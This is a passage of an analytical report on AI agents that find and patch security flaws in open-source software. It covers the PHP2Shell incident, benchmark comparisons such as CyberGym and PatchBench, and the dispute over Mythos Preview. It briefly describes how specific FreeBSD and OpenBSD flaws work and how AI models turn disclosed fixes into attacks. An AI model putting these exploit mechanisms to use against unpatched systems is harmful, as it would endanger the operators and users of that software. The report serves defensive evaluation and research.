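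Projects have responded by making reports harder or less profitable to send. According to the blog post *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, curl stopped paying bounties for minor findings because the money encouraged mass reporting. The Linux kernel's developers moved reports of AI-found bugs to a public channel, where people can see what others have already reported. The post also recommends rejecting any report without a working demonstration, which it predicts would cut worthless reports by a factor of ten. It gives no data for that prediction, but the rule would shift some of the work of checking back to the sender.

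Later accounts are more favourable. One maintainer in Patch the Planet said the engineers found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, although the project had already had a security audit and many AI searches. Another said the findings were all correct and the patches needed only minor changes. Trail of Bits chose these comments for a page that advertises the programme, so they are weak evidence about the average participant. Stenberg's praise for the quality of the reports curl received in November is more independent, but he still decided that most of those reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

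That mistake seems to be common. The maintainer who said the programme's findings were all correct also said that AI reports from elsewhere are usually right that there is a bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model, meaning what the project does and doesn't promise to protect. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical without guidance. Written security rules helped a great deal, and the documentation of PyCA, a group of Python cryptography projects, sharply reduced false positives. Removing duplicates was easier, because even simple AI tools could compare a new report with the open ones.

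Better reports may not reduce maintainers' work, because a correct report needs a fix, tests and a release, while a maintainer can close a nonsensical one in minutes. One Patch the Planet participant was pleased to have "lots of great findings" but said it would take a while to get through them.

### The race with attackers

A public fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code, work out what was wrong and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Anthropic says that a large part of the harm from software flaws comes from these already disclosed vulnerabilities, known as N-days. In June it published a study of how much language models speed up such attacks.

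Attackers may not need to see a fix to work out how to exploit a flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy that agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working attack. If so, an embargo protects users for less time than it used to, and projects need to release fixes faster. But a hurried fix is more likely to be incomplete. PHP ran into both problems in October.

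### PHP in October 2026

PHP runs on about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, the security company Calif used AI to develop working attacks and reported them privately. The two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run code on a server. *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026) explains that one flaw occurred when a request reached PHP's memory limit while PHP was still preparing data. PHP could then leave the data half-prepared and later treat it as valid.

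Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers knew about the bug before AI found it. OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found it before attackers did, which Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell*, omits this history. The important new result was a demonstration that the bug was dangerous. Overrating a bug's severity wastes maintainers' time, but this case shows that underrating a real flaw can leave it in the software for years.

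The repair was slow too. Work on one of the flaws stalled for months because the project made decisions by consensus and had few specialists, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). The project planned to give the largest web hosts the fixes before everyone else, but the flaws' identification numbers leaked, and it brought its release forward to 21 October. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages.

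Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, shipped the fixes before the embargo ended. Its chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports aren't credible. But Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the official release. Whittaker thinks the attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found the flaws independently.

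After the release, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported large-scale attack attempts and many servers still running outdated versions. Yet by 30 October, the wave of hacked websites that Whittaker had expected had not occurred. He attributes this to large hosts receiving the fixes early and to the flaws being difficult to exploit. Both explanations are plausible, but one incident can't show how much each contributed.

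In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The lack of a disaster doesn't prove that it did, because the warnings may have persuaded people to update in time.

The October release also left problems unfixed. Another PHP flaw that could let attackers run code became public two days later, and *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) still described a fix as forthcoming on 19 November. Later that day, PHP patched seven critical flaws. One of the patches dealt with an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Anyone counting fixed flaws on 21 October would have included PHP2Shell.

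### Measuring the full job

A measure that covered all of this would be:

useful output = accepted fixes that work and that users have installed ÷ total hours of human work

The hours would include checking reports, including those that turn out to be wrong, writing and testing fixes, and releasing and installing them. A fix that has reached half the affected machines could count as half a fix. Flaws that the maintainers rate as serious should count for more than minor ones.

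No programme publishes all of these numbers, but two publish enough for a rough estimate of the specialists' time. The MDASH pilot's figure of two days per project could mean two days of work by one person or by all seven researchers. With eight-hour days, the total is 96 to 672 hours, or about 2 to 12 hours for each of the 55 fixes. If only the 14 released fixes are counted, the range is about 7 to 48 hours per fix.

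Patch the Planet offers each project one engineer for a week. If all 72 codebases received exactly one 40-hour week, engineers worked 2,880 hours for 472 merged patches, or about 6.1 hours per patch. The real average may be higher, because dozens of engineers worked on the first 19 projects. At $80 an hour, the rate in the earlier cost example, 6.1 hours costs about $490, excluding the maintainers' time.

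Understanding reports can take a lot of time even when they are good. If each of the 45 reports that curl received in November took as long to understand as the ImageMagick maintainer estimated, reading alone took 23 to 45 hours, or roughly 5 to 9 hours for each of the five accepted vulnerabilities. The per-vulnerability figure slightly understates the value of that reading, since most of the other reports described ordinary bugs that may also have been worth fixing.

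Installation is the hardest part to measure because a project often can't tell who runs its software. Web hosts, cloud companies and Linux distributors could publish how many of their machines or users had a fix after a day, a week and a month.

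## Whether benchmark scores predict real results

Agents with higher benchmark scores have generally found more flaws in current software too, but their success rates there have been much lower, and the cost per flaw has probably been much higher. A benchmark can therefore rank agents correctly and still be a poor guide to their success rates and costs on real code. A correct ranking is enough for choosing between two agents, but a team setting a budget also needs to know how often a run will succeed on its own code and what each success will cost.

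### CyberGym's 34 new flaws

*CyberGym* makes the most direct comparison. It ran two of its benchmarked models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on the latest versions of 431 projects. The agents worked in OpenHands with 1,748 ready-made executables and no description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to seven confirmed, previously unknown flaws. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which led to 22. Both models found four of the same flaws, so there were 25 in all.

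The other nine flaws were found by accident during the benchmark runs. Of the 759 inputs that still crashed a repaired program, 35 also crashed the latest version. The team traced these 35 to the nine flaws, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

GPT-5 had also scored higher on the benchmark, and the team concludes that CyberGym is a "reliable proxy" for agents' real-world ability. Two models are weak evidence for this, because they would finish in the same order on the benchmark and in real use half the time by chance. Anthropic's later search of OSS-Fuzz entry points with Mythos Preview adds a third case. The last column of the table assumes one run per executable for each GPT model.

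| Model | CyberGym Level 1 score | Entry points searched | Runs that crashed current software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 1,748 | 0.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.0% | 1,748 | 3.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | about 7,000 | about 8.5% |

The order is the same in both columns, but in all three cases the crash rate on current software was only between a seventh and a tenth of the Level 1 score. That ratio isn't a reliable conversion factor, because Anthropic searched a different set of entry points at a later date, and because the number of flaws found in real software can keep rising after a benchmark score reaches 100%.

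Level 0 is a fairer comparison because the agent gets no description there either. GPT-4.1 reproduced the recorded flaw in 3.5% of Level 0 tasks, nearly four times its crash rate on current software, even though other flaws don't count at Level 0. The most likely reason is that every benchmark program contains a flaw that somebody has already triggered through that entry point. In the current versions, developers had already fixed the flaws that fuzzing had exposed.

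About 70% of the 34 new flaws were also of kinds that CyberGym's score hardly measures. Thirteen came from following a null pointer and 11 from running out of stack space, usually because of deeply nested input. Such errors often just crash the program. Null pointers account for only eight of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, and stack exhaustion doesn't appear among its crash types. When the paper came out, maintainers had patched ten of the 34 flaws, and four had CVE numbers.

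The team doesn't give a separate cost for the live search, but its GPT-4.1 benchmark runs cost about $2 each. If the live runs cost the same, GPT-4.1's search cost about $3,500, or $500 for each new flaw, compared with about $21 for each flaw it reproduced at Level 1 of the benchmark. The cost per run may carry over quite well, but the cost per success rises as the success rate falls.

### Contest systems against general agents

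Shen and colleagues ran the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a fairly realistic contest, on a later benchmark, PatchBench. Their results help show whether systems that do well in such a contest also do well on a benchmark. Trail of Bits' Buttercup and Theori's RoboDuck used GPT-5.6 Sol. Team Atlanta's Atlantis used both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with a limit of $20 per task instead of $5. The last column below shows what share of the patches that stopped the crash also passed every other check.

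| System | Place in contest | Original PoC stopped | Solved | Solved, as a share of PoCs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | did not enter | 97.2% | 59.2% | 61% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | did not enter | 98.1% | 58.2% | 59% |
| Atlantis | 1st | 92.0% | 48.4% | 53% |
| Buttercup | 2nd | 72.3% | 42.7% | 59% |
| RoboDuck | 3rd | 46.5% | 29.6% | 64% |

The three contest systems finished in the same order as in the final. That could easily be luck, since three systems would match a given order by chance one time in six, and breakdowns had influenced the contest ranking. More importantly, all three lost to general coding agents, and two of them used the same model as the winning agent.

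Buttercup and RoboDuck did worse than Codex because they often produced no working patch. When either one stopped the crash, its patch was about as likely to be correct as Codex's. On 23.5% of tasks, Buttercup's code-search component failed to find the relevant code, so it wrote no patch. If it had done as well on those tasks as on the ones where it stopped the crash, its success rate would have been about 57%, close to Codex's. RoboDuck quits when a patch fails to apply and it has no other patch on record, and it also lets the model end a run if its confidence is low. The patch-correctness comparison and the 57% estimate may both slightly overstate how well the two systems would do on the tasks they failed to patch, because those tasks could have been harder.

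Several of Atlantis's sub-agents date from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, and they follow fixed procedures that made up for those models' weak planning. One limits every patch to a single function. Another rewrites the whole set of patches from a template on each attempt. Shen and colleagues argue that with newer models these procedures waste money and stop the agent from exploring the code.

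The contest systems seem to have done badly mainly because better models had made their scaffolds obsolete, rather than because their builders had tuned them to the contest. If tuning were the main reason, they should still have an edge on the contest's own 63 flaws. Team Atlanta tested general agents on those flaws, and its best one correctly repaired about 45. All seven contest systems together had patched 43, and only automatic tests had checked those patches. The comparison shows no sign of such an edge, although it favours the general agents, which received the crashing input and had up to three attempts with feedback, while the contest systems first had to find the flaws.

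Tuning probably played some part. DARPA took points off for inaccurate patches, so it could make sense for a system to give up when unsure. PatchBench scores giving up the same as submitting a bad patch. A maintainer would usually prefer no patch to a wrong one, so the contest's scoring was closer to real work in this respect. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the old systems and the general agents on the contest flaws with the same new model, budget and starting information.

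Team Atlanta concludes that the choice of model matters more than the choice of scaffold. In its tests, changing the scaffold usually changed a model's result by only a few patches, and GitHub's Copilot did better than the model maker's own scaffold with both GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so gaps that small could be due to chance. On PatchBench, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol solved twice as many tasks in Codex as in RoboDuck. Both results could hold if current general-purpose scaffolds perform similarly to one another but better than older specialised ones. General-purpose scaffolds can still differ, though, and Opus 4.8 scored about nine points higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands. A company that puts a high-scoring model into its own scaffold may therefore not get the same score.

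### The dispute over Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic's examples included a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Within two days, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could recover much of the same analysis. Fort founded AISLE, which sells a system for finding flaws and says the value lies more in the system than in the model.

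The FreeBSD flaw is fairly simple. The program copies up to 400 bytes of login data from the network into a 128-byte buffer that has about 96 bytes left. Fort gave eight models the one function that contains the mistake, told them it handles data from the network, and asked whether it had security problems. Fort queried each model once, without tools. All eight found the overflow, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

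The OpenBSD flaw is much harder to see. Computers number the data they send each other, and OpenBSD compares two such numbers incorrectly when they are about two billion apart. An attacker can choose a number that passes two contradictory tests, which makes the program follow a null pointer and crash. Fort again supplied the relevant code, this time with a hint to consider how the numbers wrap around. One of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole chain of events, and another worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B described the OpenBSD code as "robust", although it had rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly.

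Fort acknowledges that these results are an upper bound on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous search. Others repeated the finding without that caveat. For example, Schneier wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's anecdotes with cheaper public models, but did not mention that Fort had selected the code for the models.

#### Why judging a function is easier than searching a project

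A model that labels every function vulnerable will catch every flaw it is shown. Fort ran six models three times each on the flawed and repaired versions of the FreeBSD function, after a reader pointed out that one model still reported a flaw in the repaired version. The models were right in all 18 runs on the flawed version but wrong in 12 of 18 on the repaired one. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw.

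False alarms matter much more in a whole project than in a benchmark because nearly all the project's code is sound. If one function in 1,000 has a flaw, a model that flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones will raise about 670 false alarms for each real flaw. The false-alarm rate should be lower on ordinary code than on freshly repaired functions, which look a lot like flawed ones, but even a 5% rate would mean about 50 false alarms per flaw.

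Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much it helps to narrow the search. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran five models eight times on each of two flaws, one in OpenBSD and one in FreeBSD. When the models had the whole file to read, which is still a very small part of an operating system, their main finding was right in only one of 40 runs on OpenBSD and two of 40 on FreeBSD. When they had only the flawed function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified at least part of the problem in every run on both.

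Semgrep's test was also harsher than Anthropic's search in that it used fewer runs. Mythos Preview's most serious OpenBSD finding came from about 1,000 runs. If another model could find the same flaw in 1% of its runs, eight runs would miss it 92% of the time. The scaffold also matters. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, working in a coding agent, both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one. Each file scanned cost less than $30, but Vidoc Security already knew about the flaws, so that price leaves out the cost of searching the other files.

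#### AISLE's search of the whole FreeBSD kernel

AISLE responded with a simple scanner, described in Fort's *System Over Model*, that sends every file to a cheap model. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its findings several times, using text searches across the project. It can't run code. On the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in its family, found the flaw in two of three runs.

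The repeated reviews also stopped the false alarms on the repaired code. GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly reported a flaw there in all three earlier runs, but in none of the three runs with the scanner. This supports Fort's view that a good system can make up for a weak model. However, the test checked only for that one flaw, so the scanner may still have raised false alarms about other parts of the file.

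Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest, and several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one by the time Fort wrote, and the security team was looking into another, a 26-year-old memory error. Model fees for this scan, a similar scan of OpenBSD and all related tests came to less than $100.

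This is good evidence that a cheap model can find a real flaw without anyone choosing the code for it, but much weaker evidence that it can replace an expensive model. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 findings were wrong or how long the review took, and most of the hundreds of findings got no such review. The published tests of the scanner don't include the harder OpenBSD flaw. Of 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier, the scanner reliably detected only a handful, and Fort chose the most reliably detected of those for the comparison table. Some of the others were not detected by any model he tried.

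Models also seem to need a minimum level of ability to search for flaws. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer who added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998 describes a search workflow he built on an open model, GLM 5.1. A smaller model he tried couldn't run the workflow.

AISLE later counted three FreeBSD security advisories credited to itself and three to Anthropic from about the same period. AISLE's three show that its full system can find flaws that matter to FreeBSD's maintainers. The tie doesn't establish which system is better at searching, because neither company has published how many runs it made or how much it spent on them.

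### Similar scores, different abilities

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored almost the same on CyberGym (81.8% and 83%) but much further apart on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 reached it on one or two. The security company XBOW also found that Mythos Preview was much better at spotting a website's flaws from its source code, though GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run.

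Two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, were 16 points apart on CyberGym, with Mythos Preview ahead. Anthropic also had both models try to write attacks for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. CyberGym ranked the models correctly but didn't show how large this gap was, because it gives no credit for anything beyond crashing the program.

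Even the ranking of models can change on other kinds of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* covers flaws that let one user reach another user's data, like the missing ownership check in Lunary. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 by the share of known flaws it found, behind an open model that cost $4.29 a run. Semgrep warns that the comparison is uneven because a language model graded Mythos's answers while a fixed matching rule graded the others, and because Mythos was running in a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once. The result is weak evidence about Mythos, but it is a good reason not to choose a tool for web applications by its score on memory errors.

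### Do benchmarks understate or overstate ability?

The best argument that benchmarks understate what agents can do is that a real search can continue after one cheap attempt. Removing the $10 cap raised Opus 4.6's success rate on CyberGym-E2E from 37.9% to 62.6%. Different models also solve different tasks. In the early CyberGym tests, the best model reproduced 17.9% of the flaws, but at least one of the 11 models reproduced 27.2%. When a sanitizer can confirm a crash at almost no cost, a low success rate per run may be good enough. An agent with a 1% chance of finding a flaw in each run has a 95% chance of finding it within 300 runs, if the runs are independent. In addition, when a benchmark counts only one recorded flaw per task, a run that finds a different flaw is scored as a failure, as first happened with nine of CyberGym's new flaws.

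Benchmarks may overstate agents' ability, partly because they give agents help. A short description of the flaw nearly tripled GPT-4.1's success rate. Most tasks come with a program that builds and an entry point that reaches the flaw, and every task contains a flaw. Weak grading also counts failed fixes as successes, which nearly doubled the patching rate on PatchBench's tasks, and agents may have memorized some answers. These advantages multiply. Suppose an agent scores 60%, but only half of a company's projects build without trouble, one in five of those contains a flaw the agent could find, and 70% of its fixes are sound. Then about 4% of its runs will end in a sound fix. The last three inputs to this calculation are invented, but none is extreme.

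Both arguments can be right because they apply to different questions. The first matters more for judging whether a determined attacker could find a flaw in a product, since an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. The second is stronger for a company that wants to know what a typical run on its own code will produce. This fits the live results so far, in which large searches have found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, while most individual runs on OSS-Fuzz projects have found nothing.

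### A study that would settle it

To test all three kinds of prediction, researchers would need to run the same agents on a benchmark and on current software under the same conditions. They would first publish the list of agents, the exact model versions and instructions, the budget for each run and the rules for counting a success. Eight agents with widely spaced scores would be a reasonable sample. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, and equals 1 when they are identical. With eight agents, it has to reach about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

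The researchers would then draw live projects at random, so that nobody could choose ones that suit a particular agent. Half could come from OSS-Fuzz and half from widely used software without entry points, where the agents would have to build the program and write the entry point themselves. If one agent found a real flaw in 10% of projects and another in 20%, the study would need about 200 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

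A test of these agents should give an ordinary fuzzer the same budget, because one fuzzer found more than half of the planted flaws in DARPA's contest. Researchers could also plant new flaws in private copies of some projects to measure how many flaws each agent misses.

Reviewers shouldn't know which agent wrote a report, or whether it came from an agent at all. The organisers would put every report into the same format and mix in known flaws and known false alarms to check the reviewers' accuracy. Two reviewers would judge each report separately, and only confirmed flaws would go to the maintainers, each with a tested fix. The final measure would be how many of those fixes the maintainers accept.

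Most of the money would go to review. Three $10 runs by each of the eight agents on 200 projects would cost at most $48,000. If each agent submitted one report per project and both reviewers spent 45 minutes on each report, the review would take 2,400 hours, or $192,000 at $80 an hour. The total of about $240,000 would be a lot for an academic group but very little for the companies whose models would be tested.

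The organisers would have to publish every run and its cost, including runs that found nothing, broke down or ended in a refusal. They could release the totals immediately and the details of each flaw after it was fixed. Models change within months, so they would also need to repeat a smaller version of the study every year on a new sample of projects.
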